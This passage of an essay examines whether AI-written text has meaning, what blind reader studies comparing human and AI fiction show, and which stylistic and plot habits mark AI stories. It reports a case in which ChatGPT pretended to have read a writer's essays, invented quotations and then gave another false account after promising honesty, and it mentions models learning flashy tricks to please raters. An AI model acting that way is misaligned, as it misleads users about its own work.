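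Their description of the model's aim also fits pre-training better than the rewards of post-training. Stone and Stojnić don't think those rewards help much. The rewards attach to pieces of text, and a system that scores text might favour answers beginning with "yes" whatever claim they endorse, whereas someone who wants to communicate a particular claim would care which one it was.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that chatbots are useful, and they explain why with an example adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. An ant crawling across sand leaves a trail that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window." Sita automatically reads it as if a competent English speaker had written it, and she thinks of either the animal or the sports equipment. If pressed, she agrees that the trail means nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the term "ersatz meaning" for the meaning a reader assigns by pretending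 that there was a speaker.

People can learn from ersatz meaning. For example, a chatbot asked whether any mammals can fly might answer that a bat is a mammal that can fly. On this view, there is no fact about whether "bat" in the answer means the animal or the sports equipment. The reader takes it to mean the animal, because only that reading makes the answer relevant and true, and so gains a true belief. The pretence presumably works so often because most of the people who wrote such sentences in the training text meant the animal.

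The reader of the detective story can't choose between the two meanings of "bat" by asking which makes the sentence true. Someone who has just read the autopsy scene will think of the weapon, and someone who remembers the flapping will think of the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to say that neither has misunderstood. A reader of novels seems to lose little by this, because reading fiction already involves pretending that a narrator is describing real events.

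### Ordinary meaning without a speaker's intention

Stone and Stojnić start from a complaint about ChatGPT. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked it to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It said it would read them as an editor would, called one "stunning" and quoted lines as hers that she had never written. It hadn't retrieved the essays. Stone and Stojnić point out that calling these answers false requires accepting that they mean something.

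Defenders of ersatz meaning could restate the complaint that ChatGPT made false claims about its abilities by saying that it produced strings readers tend to interpret as such claims. Stone and Stojnić find such restatements cumbersome, and they worry that the same treatment would reduce human speech to whatever a listener makes of it. Awkwardness is weak evidence against a description, since a correct one can be awkward, and Stone and Stojnić's cases of human error are more persuasive.

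Suppose a doctor sends a nurse a text message he meant for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm," and the nurse gives a patient a test at four. The doctor never intended to instruct the nurse, but it would be bizarre to tell the nurse that the message had no meaning. Or suppose a person who wants to talk about cats accidentally says that rats belong to the family Felidae. In a quiz, the speaker would lose a point, because "rats" kept its ordinary meaning even though the speaker intended neither the word nor the claim.

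The quiz is a better test than Sita and the window, because Sita said the word she intended to say, so her case can't show whether the word or the intention fixed the meaning. In the quiz, the contestant says a word she didn't intend, and the judges go by the word. But she was still speaking English on purpose to an audience. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that a slip gets its meaning from a practice in which the speaker intends to take part, while a model doesn't take part in anything on purpose. The quiz shows that a word can mean something its speaker didn't intend, but not whether a word can mean something when its producer never intends anything.

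Stone and Stojnić argue that text can have meaning without an author's intention, and they base this on an account of what makes something a word. People store words in a mental lexicon, and speaking activates an entry automatically, sometimes the wrong one. On their account, the word a speaker produces depends on which entry was activated and on that entry's history. "Racket" meaning a noise goes back to Middle English speakers who coined it to imitate a sound, while the tennis kind goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand. A model forms its entries from text that people wrote, so its words share those histories. Waves have no lexicon, so Stone and Stojnić agree with Knapp and Michaels that marks left by a wave aren't words.

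One argument that text can have meaning without an author's intention is a comparison with chess programs, which make real chess moves although they aren't trying to follow the rules. On this view, a chatbot's sentence can have its ordinary meaning even if the chatbot means nothing by it.

On their account, the question about the attic has an answer in principle. If the blood and the broken skull earlier in the story pushed the model's representation of "bat" towards the sports sense, the sentence is about the weapon, even if every reader thinks of the animal. Researchers would have to look inside the model to find out. They might find a representation between the two senses, and it is unclear what the account implies then.

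Pronouns are harder, and novels are full of them. The dominant view among philosophers is that the speaker's intention fixes whom "she" refers to on a given occasion. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language fix the reference. They use an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear a mistake because the parallel between the clauses makes "her" refer to Reagan, even though a charitable listener could easily work out that the speaker meant Thatcher. The example is good, but their general claim requires rules like this to settle what almost every pronoun in a book refers to, and it is much more controversial than the claim about slips of the tongue.

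### Finding the intention somewhere else

Other philosophers accept that meaning needs something like an intention and argue that a chatbot's output has one behind it. The most direct way to argue this is to say that models have minds. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose view Stone and Stojnić summarise, hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent that knows, believes and wants things. On this view, the bat in the attic is whichever one the model had in mind. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what a communicative intention would be in such a system. Evidence that models plan ahead is relevant, but planning how a line will end doesn't amount to intending that a reader recognise something.

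Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen require less for a word to refer to something. Someone who learned the name "Peano" from an unreliable web page can still refer to the mathematician, even if everything she believes about him is false, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model gets its words in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the speaker must at least intend to use the name as others do. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Saul Kripke, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, and so no longer uses it for the emperor. The detective story raises a further problem, because the English-speaking community uses "bat" for both things. Learning the word from that community therefore doesn't determine which one is in the attic.

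Cappelen and Dever have also proposed that a term refers to the main source of the information that a system associates with it from training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye test this on the name Muhammad, which millions of people share. If a famous boxer dominates the training text, then by this rule a chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score is referring to the boxer. The rule would also give "bat" the same meaning in every story about a bat in an attic, regardless of the plot.

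Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a language model to a photocopier. A photocopy of *Silent Spring* means what Rachel Carson meant, although the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree about photocopies, because a copier preserves the meaning of the page it copies. But a new detective story written by a model isn't a copy of an earlier one, so no earlier author's intention settles whether a "bat" in it is an animal or a club.

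Developers are another possible source of meaning. A bank's form letter means something because its designers decided what each line should tell the customer, and automatic signs at railway stations work the same way. Stone and Stojnić point out that a chatbot's developers made no such decisions about its sentences.

The user is a better candidate. If she asked for a chapter in which the detective finds the murder weapon, she can say with some authority that the bat is the weapon. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye seem to leave room for this, in a passing remark about outputs that piggyback on a user's prompt. If she only asked for a detective story, she had no bat in mind until she read the line. She can then decide that it is the weapon, or keep the sentence because it is ambiguous. Either way, she begins to mean the sentence when she edits it.

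Finally, some writers locate meaning in the reader. Gunkel, in *Does Writing have a Future?*, develops Barthes's view that a text comes together in its reader and argues that machine text is "unauthorized" but still meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also think readers supply the meaning of a chatbot's text, but they call this a pretence, while Gunkel thinks writing has always worked this way. If he is right, the two readers who disagree about the attic can't settle the matter by asking what the author meant, and they couldn't have even if the author were human.

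The American legal scholars Ronald Collins and David Skover apply a similar idea to free-speech law. They argue that it should protect the output of programs such as Siri because listeners find that output meaningful and useful. Siraganian objects that usefulness to a listener doesn't turn output into speech. Her objection is strongest where the listener needs to know that someone is speaking.

### Writing that needs someone to mean it

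A reader can enjoy the detective story whichever of these positions is correct, because either its sentences have their ordinary meanings or she can supply them. Bunz (2026), in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things*, argues that a model's calculation of meaning relates to the world differently from ours even when the two look alike. This difference may never matter to the reader of a detective story, but it matters a great deal in work that people value partly because somebody means it.

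Testimony is the clearest case. When a witness tells a court that a lorry ran a red light, her sentence counts as evidence because she was there and lawyers can question her. A model could generate the same sentence, and it could be true, but it wouldn't come from someone who saw the event. Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that if models don't assert anything, their outputs aren't testimony, and they leave open how people gain knowledge from those outputs. People might learn from a chatbot as they learn from a thermometer, which can be reliable even though it makes no assertions.

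Reporting depends on testimony. The feature on the rural maternity ward, for example, rests on what the people in it told the freelancer. The fake quotations in Guinzburg's case could misrepresent her essay only because they had meaning.

In a memoir, the word "I" has to refer to a real person. A language model could write "My father taught me to swim in a quarry" in a novel, and it would be a good sentence. In a memoir of a life nobody lived, the same sentence refers to no father and no quarry. Ghostwriting shows that the person who means a sentence needn't be the one who composed it. A retired footballer can read a ghostwritten chapter and stand by every line because he knows whether the events in it happened. He could do the same with a model's draft, but he would have to notice any childhood events the model had invented.

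Apologies work in a similar way. After Guinzburg challenged it, ChatGPT produced the line "I owe you a full, honest response here" and then another false account of which essays it had read. The line had the ordinary meaning of a confession, though no one was confessing. A company director who signs an apology drafted by a model can make it a real one by regretting the harm and doing something about it. If the company sends it automatically to everyone who complains, it expresses no one's regret.

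Some instructions, such as a recipe that works, are useful even if nobody meant them, but an order or a law also needs somebody with the authority to issue it. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) describes how Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, typed a 49-word prompt into ChatGPT and got back a complete draft law with justifications. The 35-member council adopted it, and in November 2023 he revealed that ChatGPT had written it. He had kept quiet because he thought the council would otherwise have refused to vote on it.

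Rabanos and Spaić argue that text generated without any intention can be law. The Brazilian case only partly supports this, because the councillors voted for the text, much as legislators elsewhere vote for bills that their staff wrote. They may not have intended each clause, but they intended to pass the law. A Massachusetts bill on AI, which the state senator Barry Finegold wrote with ChatGPT's help, includes an instruction to attribute any errors to its human authors and not to the language model.

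A writer who signs a model's draft takes on the same responsibility. A novelist has to decide that she wants the sentences, and a reporter also has to check whether they are true.

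## Blind comparisons of human and AI writing

Readers can enjoy or dislike a chatbot's story even if philosophers disagree about whether it means anything. Researchers test this with blind comparisons, in which people choose between texts without knowing who or what wrote them. The method probably fits Wimsatt and Beardsley's view that a work should be judged without considering its author's intention, since the readers have only the words to go on.

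Blind comparisons seem to contradict each other, with readers preferring the AI text in some tests and the human text almost every time in others. The outcome depends heavily on who is reading and how the researchers got the model to write. It also depends on how much of the text someone had planned before the model started, which is easy to miss in a headline.

### Two early contests

In an influential early study from 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked ordinary readers to tell AI-generated poems from the work of famous poets. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a paper on how book buyers react to suspected machine authorship, the readers got 46.6% right and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

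That score is slightly worse than chance. Someone who can't see any difference between the two kinds of poem gets about half right, so people who do reliably worse must be noticing a difference and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Porter and Machery's explanation, quoted in the Read Max newsletter's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, is that the AI poems were simpler, so people without training understood them more easily, liked them better, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence.

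The preference for easy poems predates computers. A commenter on the newsletter recalls that in the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave Cambridge undergraduates poems without the poets' names, and they tended to praise the mediocre ones and dismiss the difficult ones.

Also in 2024, Guillermo Marco, Julio Gonzalo and two colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with the novelist Patricio Pron. Pron wrote 60 synopses of imaginary films, each about 600 words long, and GPT-4 wrote 120. Six critics, editors and literature teachers scored them for qualities such as originality and narrative voice, without knowing which were GPT-4's. In *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno calculated from those scores that the experts had favoured GPT-4's work about 13% of the time.

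Both contests used models that their makers have long since replaced, so neither result measures a current system. We also can't learn much from comparing the results, because the contests differed in genre, model, human competitors and readers. To find out how much the readers matter, a study would need to show the same texts to both kinds of reader.

### Fifty authors to imitate

Chakrabarty and colleagues compared human and AI imitations of 50 award-winning authors, from Ernest Hemingway to Han Kang. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all students or graduates of leading American master's (MFA) programmes in creative writing. For each author, three of the writers wrote imitations of up to 450 words. The writers earned $75 a passage and had no time limit. Three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, followed the same written instructions. This produced 150 pairs, each with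 one human and one AI passage.

The 28 writers then served as the expert readers, though none judged their own work. The lay readers were 516 college-educated people recruited online in the United States and Britain. For some pairs, readers chose the better-written passage. For others, they also saw the famous author's original and chose the imitation closer to its style. The readers made 10,920 judgements in total, including those in the fine-tuning part of the experiment.

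When the models worked from instructions alone, the experts clearly preferred the human passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios of 0.13 for writing quality and 0.16 for style, where 1 would mean no preference and anything lower favours the human writers.

These odds ratios make the gap look wider than it was. If experts pick the AI passage 27 times in 100, its odds of winning are 27 to 73, or 0.37, and the human passage's odds are 73 to 27, or 2.7. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 0.14, close to the reported figure for quality. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe ratios of this size as a six- to eight-fold preference for human writing, but that compares odds, not how often experts chose each passage. Experts chose the human passage a little under three times as often as the AI passage, which is still a decisive result.

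One pair shows what bothered the experts. The passage imitates Tony Tulathimutte and follows a man called Kant, who comes out as gay in a mass email and is oddly disappointed when everybody is nice about it. GPT-4o wrote that the following weeks stretched out like an overcooked spaghetti noodle. All three experts preferred the MFA writer's version, and two of them criticised the spaghetti simile.

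The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on 30 of the living authors. They bought each author's complete works as e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn these descriptions back into the author's prose, keeping the passage that the contestants had to imitate out of the training data. Each model wrote one passage, and readers compared it with the three human versions.

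The experts now preferred the AI passages, choosing them about 74% of the time for style (odds ratio 8.16) and about 58% of the time for quality (1.87). Lay readers chose them for quality roughly 70% of the time (odds ratio 5.42). In Kant's case, the passage that had beaten GPT-4o three votes to none lost to the fine-tuned version by the same score. One expert praised the fine-tuned version's "idiosyncratic narrative voice".

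The experts' preference on style is large and hard to explain away. Their preference on quality is much smaller. It rests on 270 judgements, and the data are consistent with values from about 52% to 63%. The comparisons used only 30 machine passages, all from versions of one model. In the first version of the paper, which had fewer lay readers, the AI passage was preferred in more than half of the quality comparisons for 23 of the 30 authors, but the lead was statistically clear for only ten.

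The amount an author had written made no visible difference, even though the researchers had only two books by Tulathimutte to train on and 22 by Haruki Murakami. This matters commercially because it suggests that a model could learn to imitate an author early in their career.

Chakrabarty and colleagues think that fine-tuning worked by removing the mannerisms of AI prose, such as clichés. The AI-text detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more strongly the detector rated a prompted passage as AI writing, the less experts tended to like it, and fine-tuning largely removed this link. Clichés explained only about a sixth of the link, so the experts were objecting to other things as well.

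### One experiment in two papers

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, January 2026) reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the models had only instructions, but preferred AI writing in 62% of cases after the models were fine-tuned.

The two papers report the same experiment. Both describe 28 expert writers, the same 50 authors and 30 fine-tuned models, and 150 pairs followed by 90, and their statistics for agreement among the experts are identical. The first version of the longer paper also had the same number of lay readers, 131, before Chakrabarty and colleagues raised it to 516. The experts' verdict is therefore one piece of evidence, not two. The longer paper adds several hundred lay readers, and the 2026 paper adds interviews.

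The percentages differ because the two papers count differently. Chakrabarty and Dhillon count pairs, and a majority of three expert readers decides the winner of each. This exaggerates the readers' preferences. If three readers each independently had a 73% chance of preferring the human passage, at least two of them would do so about 82% of the time. Similarly, a 58% chance of preferring the AI passage would become 62%. The table gives the share of pairs in which most readers chose the AI passage.

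| What readers judged | Experts | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted models | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Style, prompted models | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Quality, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Style, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 81.1% | 80.0% |

Chakrabarty and Dhillon's abstract overstates the result a little in describing lay readers as consistently preferring AI writing. When judging style, those readers were slightly more likely to choose the human writing over that of prompted models. The 56% preference for AI on quality is also a small lead across 150 pairs. Chakrabarty and colleagues later found that a larger group of 516 clearly preferred the AI passages on quality, but still had no clear preference on style.

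GPT-4o is the only model that was tested both with instructions alone and after fine-tuning, so it gives the fairest view of what fine-tuning changed. Experts preferred its writing in 12% of quality comparisons when it had only instructions, and in about five times as many after fine-tuning. Its results among lay readers hardly changed, because they already liked the version without fine-tuning. A company that only wanted to please lay readers with passages of this length would have had little reason to pay for fine-tuning.

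### The writers' reactions

A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of the 28 writers by video for about an hour each. A few days before the interview, each writer received a list of 15 pairs in which the AI passage had won. In ten, the AI passage had beaten the writer's own work, and in the other five the writer had chosen it over a colleague's.

One writer was "pretty horrified". Another had searched their own work for something nobody could mimic. A third, who had heard that AI only recycles clichés, now thought it was a competent writer, at least line by line, that was sometimes funny and understood irony. Chakrabarty and Dhillon call the effect an identity crisis. But the list contained only pairs the writers had lost. They might have been less shaken if they had also seen the pairs they won, which were most of those against prompted models.

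Some of the writers questioned their own judging. One suspected that they had looked mainly for readability and chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one. Others blamed the conditions, with some reason. One pointed out that they had been doing a paid task with limited time, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon accept that money may not bring out a writer's best work and that MFA writers may not be especially good mimics. One writer said that the sameness of AI prose was no different from the sameness that American MFA programmes encourage. If so, the human competitors may have been easier to match than a more varied group.

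After losing on quality, several writers in effect shifted from defending the output to defending the practice of writing. One said that writing is "a way of seeing or a way of thinking", and that AI takes away what the process gives the writer. The writers' disappointment doesn't make this claim less likely to be true, though their change of mind could seem convenient. Chiang had also made a version of the claim before any of these results existed.

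### Why expert and lay readers disagree

Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked every reader to justify each choice in a few sentences. Lay readers tended to write that a passage flowed, was well organised or was easy to follow. When a passage moved them, they said so, usually without explaining how. The experts wrote more, averaging 126 words against 79, and quoted particular lines. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery and whether the tone was earned. They disliked passages that explained what the reader could already see.

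One lay reader of an imitation of David Foster Wallace asked why the sentences were so unbearably long. This is a reasonable complaint about how pleasant the passage is to read, but Wallace is famous for very long sentences, so it doesn't show that the writer failed to do what he set out to do.

Marco and colleagues looked for the same split on a larger scale. They combined five earlier datasets, including the Pron contest, for a total of 1,471 short texts and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and variation in emotional tone, and trained a separate statistical model for each reader to predict which of two texts that reader would score higher. A program then sorted the readers into two groups by the features that contributed most to these predictions, without any information about who was an expert.

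The groups matched expertise quite well. One was mostly lay readers, whose choices depended on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. In one of the datasets, the AI texts that such readers often preferred had longer sentences and a wider vocabulary than the human ones, but still scored as easier to read. The other group was mostly critics and professional writers, whose choices depended more on the mix of themes, the rhythm of the sentences and changes in feeling. The human texts they favoured were less cheerful on average. Literature students fell between the two groups.

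Marco and colleagues conclude that there may be no universal standard of good writing, only standards that different readers apply. But critics and lay readers may also have seemed to apply different standards because they read different texts, since a feature can help predict a reader's choices only if the texts they compare differ in that feature. The critics in these datasets mostly compared machine texts with Pron's work or stories from The New Yorker, while the lay readers saw synopses by average writers or stories from a general collection. Readers favoured the AI text 58% of the time in the dataset with average human writers and only 2% of the time in the one with New Yorker fiction.

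The Chakrabarty experiment avoids this weakness because experts and lay readers judged identical pairs. With prompted models, most experts chose the AI passage in 17.3% of the quality comparisons, while most lay readers chose it in 56%. A gap that large on the same texts must come from the readers. The gap nearly disappeared with fine-tuned models, which suggests that the experts had objected to particular faults that the lay readers either didn't notice or didn't mind.

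Lay readers also hardly agreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement and is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For quality, the experts' kappa was 0.41 on the prompted passages and 0.67 on the fine-tuned ones. No group of lay readers had a kappa above 0.26 on anything. A result such as "lay readers preferred AI" therefore describes a slight average preference among people with very different tastes, and is a poor guide to what any one reader will like.

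These results don't show that the experts are right. A publisher of literary fiction should worry more about their change of mind, because it needs editors and reviewers to admire its books. Lay readers matter more to a publisher of light romance, and they had no strong objection to the prompted models in the first place.

### Who had already done the planning

For the imitation of Ottessa Moshfegh, the instructions contained twenty passages from her books, a paragraph describing her style and an account, about 190 words long, of the 250-word scene to be written. In the account, a narrator remembers a distracted phone call with her friend Reva, who was at the gym. On September 11 the narrator buys a video recorder to tape the news, while a man called Trevor is on his honeymoon in Barbados. Reva is lost. The narrator watches the tape repeatedly for comfort and sees a woman who looks like Reva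 leap from the North Tower, and she admires the woman's beauty and courage.

Moshfegh made nearly every large decision in that scene, including the honeymoon, the video recorder and the choice to end on the falling woman. The researchers had English literature PhD students choose the 50 authors and describe their styles. The instructions set the length. Almost all the planning, in Flower and Hayes's sense, was already done, which left mostly the task of putting ideas into words.

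The human writers received the same instructions as the prompted models, so the comparison was fair, but it tested only one part of the job. Writers couldn't use a talent for noticing what is worth writing about, or an original voice. Chakrabarty and Dhillon answer that choosing words, syntax and framing still takes originality, and that young writers have always learned by imitation. That is true, and it is why the results are interesting. The closest paid work would be ghostwriting from a detailed outline in a house style.

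This design also matters for Chiang's argument about short prompts. The fine-tuned models worked from a one-line request and a description of the scene, without the twenty extracts. In Moshfegh's case the description was about three-quarters as long as the passage to be written, which is closer to the program Chiang imagined that takes in as many words as it returns. The result therefore doesn't refute him, but it does count against the idea that whatever a model adds at the sentence level will be dull, because most experts preferred the fine-tuned model's sentences to a trained writer's.

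The fine-tuned models had two further advantages. They had trained on everything the author had published except the one passage, while the human writers were given only twenty extracts, plus whatever they happened to have read. The researchers also tidied up the models' work. They generated a new passage in the rare cases where one copied the original or left out part of the scene, and they had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and slips of logic. These are small parts of an editor's job, but the researchers decided to do them, not the models.

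Chakrabarty and Dhillon left the original authors' published passages out of the comparison because readers might have recognised them or found them online. The experiment therefore shows that a model can imitate Moshfegh better than an MFA writer can, but not whether it can write as well as she does.

A larger but looser test followed in March 2026, when more than 86,000 people compared human and AI passages in an online New York Times quiz. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who cite the quiz in support of their own findings, report that 54% preferred the AI passages. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) quotes the newspaper's description of its method, which was to ask AI to choose "an existing piece of strong writing" and then write its own version. The blogger, who picked the human passage three times out of five, objects that the model therefore chose the passages it would be compared with,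 and that some of them weren't especially good. The model also took its subjects from those passages. Given these advantages, a 54% preference for the AI versions isn't very impressive.

### Newer models and longer texts

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all date from 2024, and their makers have replaced them several times. Chakrabarty and colleagues expected their results to hold for later versions because other researchers had found that different models wrote similarly and that their writing wasn't improving. That assumption was risky, and the poor results of prompted models are now the part of the experiment most likely to be out of date. The fine-tuning result should be more likely to hold, since repeating the process with a stronger model would presumably work at least as well.

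Length is a more serious limit. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that a 450-word passage may not show how a writer handles plot, structure or character development, and that it can't support conclusions about long texts. They also wrote that AI couldn't yet produce long, coherent narratives without human help, although the 9,500-word romance by Claude Opus 4.6 shows that this was changing.

*AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (June 2026) tested much longer texts. Keen readers of fiction compared a professional translation of an 8,000-word book excerpt with an AI translation of it. At 25 to 30 pages, the excerpt was long enough for small irritations to accumulate. The readers often found the AI version readable and sometimes preferred it, but overall they preferred the human one.

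A model does even less of the writer's work when it translates, because the original author has already decided every event, character and line of dialogue, leaving only the wording. This is something like Chiang's reworded thriller. Readers who care which translation they get care about the sentences, as he said they would. But a translator also has to understand a foreign text correctly, so a model that translates worse than humans might do better writing its own story.

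### Guessing who wrote it

Read Max argues that people who take these tests may not be judging quality. When texts are labelled, people consistently prefer the one labelled as human, even if a machine wrote it. Language models acting as judges show the same bias more strongly. Read Max infers that readers in a blind test guess from style which text is human and then prefer that one. If they wrongly believe that smooth prose is human and awkward prose is artificial, they will choose the AI text because they think a person wrote it.

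This fits Porter and Machery's poetry readers well. It is difficult to confirm from their choices alone, because someone who likes a passage and believes a person wrote it could have formed either opinion first. It might also apply to the experts, in the opposite direction. Chakrabarty and colleagues suspect that the MFA readers recognised the feel of AI writing in the prompted passages and rated their quality lower as a result. They point out that the experts' verdicts on style and quality were closely linked for those passages, and much less so after fine-tuning. But the spaghetti simile would be bad whoever had written it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by falsely labelling some passages and checking whether the experts' complaints depend on the label or the prose.

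A test can also be blind for some readers and not for others. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to spot personal profiles written by AI, and got between 50% and 52% right. Training raises the figure only to about 55%. Yet people who use language models every day for writing identify AI nonfiction with high accuracy, and give specific reasons. As more readers gain that experience, blind comparisons will become harder to run. Readers' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Some readers in the translation test relied on signs such as long dashes, or assumed that AI doesn't swear. The fine-tuned imitation of Tulathimutte, which is obscene, would have fooled readers who made that assumption.

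Readers in a bookshop can usually see an author's name on the cover and may have heard how the book was made. People judge the same piece of creative writing to be less authentic and less enjoyable when they believe AI helped to write it, according to the University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026). A blind comparison can't detect this effect because readers aren't told who or what wrote each text. Chakrabarty and colleagues say they don't know whether their readers would have made the same choices with labels. They add that labels might not determine what people buy, because someone who would rather read a person's novel may still choose an AI-written one if it is much cheaper, and their readers didn't have to pay for either.

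## What analysis of AI prose finds

Blind comparisons show which text readers prefer, but much less about the text itself. The overcooked spaghetti noodle that expert readers complained about in GPT-4o's writing was one example of a habit that bloggers were cataloguing at about the same time. Researchers have since counted such habits across tens of thousands of stories. The counts are evidence about whether the faults of AI prose come from a lack of intention or from training.

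### Striking phrases that don't add up

In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued in "Hydrogen Jukeboxes" that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, crams its fiction with what the poet Allen Ginsberg called "eyeball kicks", flashy phrases that impress a reader immediately. In May 2026 Scott Alexander discussed the idea in "Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes", a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, with examples from R1 and from an experimental OpenAI model for writing fiction.

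In one example, a jar holding a character's laughter shatters, and the sound pools on the floorboards "like liquid amber" before it starts to ferment. The laughter is like glass, then resin, then wine. Each image is vivid, but nobody can picture all three at once. In another, a woman's shadow unspools from her feet, and she finds it under the kitchen table, coiled "like a serpent made of smoke". A third passage has "emotions dyed and draped over sentences", which Alexander thinks more or less makes sense and grates on him only because something similar appears every few lines.

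The bloggers Nostalgebraist and Coagulopath noticed the same formulas in the writing of several models. These are attaching something abstract to something you can touch, reusing a few images such as shadows, echoes and heartbeats, and repeatedly denying one thing in order to assert another.

Alexander guesses that both models learned from ratings by people with little training in judging prose. A model that has to please such raters, and can't write anything subtler, learns a few tricks that work on them. His own parody describes a woman's lips as "the whispering echo of a granite conundrum", which sounds literary only at first. From this he develops a theory that bad taste is the overuse of easy tricks that appeal to nearly everyone but that people who know the form are tired of. Good taste means avoiding those tricks so that people can notice subtler patterns.

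Alexander finds a human parallel to AI prose in an essay by a Kenyan writer whom people accuse of sounding like ChatGPT. Kenyan pupils used to have forty minutes to write an English composition that could decide which secondary school they went to. Teachers told them to open with a proverb and show off their vocabulary, so their characters strode purposefully instead of walking. He thinks pupils with limited English, trying to impress examiners with limited English, got the same result as a model that has to impress its raters.

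Alexander also doubts that refined taste is worth much. If critics ban every easy trick and then every moderately easy one, nearly everything becomes ugly to everyone, apart from a few works that a few connoisseurs can appreciate. His toddler gets more joy from a song called "Choo Choo Train" than Alexander remembers getting from anything. If he is right, an AI story that delights someone who has read two AI stories could annoy someone who has read two hundred. Researchers could test this by having one group read twenty AI stories in a row and another read twenty human ones, then comparing how fast their ratings fall.

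### Habits of plot and theme

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI stories would still be recognisable without their style. They had a model infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 short stories in published anthologies, then gave every prompt to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The resulting collection, including the originals, contained 61,608 stories averaging about 4,750 words.

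Another model compared outlines of 600 of these stories and proposed questions that might separate the human ones from the rest, such as how often the narrative jumps in time. Gemini 3 Flash answered the resulting 304 questions for every story. Russell and colleagues trained a classifier on the answers, leaving out the 47 questions about style.

The classifier achieved a macro-F1 of 93.2%, which rose to 96% when the style questions were added. Macro-F1 averages a classifier's scores on human and AI stories equally, which matters when there are five AI stories for every human one. A program that labelled every story AI would be right five times in six, but its macro-F1 would be only about 45%. The table lists some of the differences the researchers found.

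| Share of stories in which | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices drive the resolution | 69% | 46% |
| The story ends in understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| Bodily sensations convey emotion | 81% | 38% |
| The text names emotions outright | 8% | 29% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
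| The narrator addresses the reader | 7% | 28% |

Human writers have these habits too. More than half of the human narrators explained the theme, so a stated moral in a single story doesn't prove that a machine wrote it. Writing teachers tell students to show and not tell, and the models, oddly, follow this advice closely for feelings but ignore it for meaning. A character's chest tightens, the lamp dims, and then the narrator says what the character has learned. This supports Kirsch, who got a lesson from ChatGPT whatever kind of story he asked for.

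The human stories also differed more from one another. Among the six stories written for each prompt, the human one had the most unusual combination of features 57.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. Each model also had its own habits. Gossip moved the plot in 64% of GPT-5.4's stories, 88% of Gemini's stories had a bleak setting, and events escalated least in Claude's.

Russell and colleagues then had Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, purple prose and other stylistic faults. The classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. Fixing the sentences of an AI story may therefore leave most of what makes it recognisable as AI-written.

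The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The human authors had planned their stories before anyone reduced them to a prompt, and a prompt that gives the premise may omit the flashbacks. The models wrote one draft, while editors had selected the stories in the anthologies. Unusual stories also aren't necessarily good, since some are unusual because they are a mess.

In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), who work for a company called Pageshift Entertainment, studied what a story withholds from its reader. They trained a fairly small model to write novels and compared its first chapters with those that two leading general models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, wrote from the same 360 prompts. A language model extracted information from each chapter, and fixed rules determined whether the chapter passed each of seven tests drawn from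 narrative theory.

One test was whether important questions were still open at the end of the chapter. Both general models passed less than 8% of the time, and the fiction model passed 32.2%. Zierstek and colleagues suggest that assistants learn to answer questions and resolve uncertainty, whereas a novelist has to delay the answer. The undergraduate on the Effective Altruism Forum had noticed the same fault in AI novels, whose suspenseful passages give away the secret.

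The fiction model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven tests, but Claude beat the fiction model on three, including whether the opening situation is clear and whether the point of view stays under control. The company that built the fiction model also devised the tests, and passing them doesn't show that readers would enjoy the chapter. Even the fiction model failed to keep its questions open about two-thirds of the time.

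### Whether models are growing more alike

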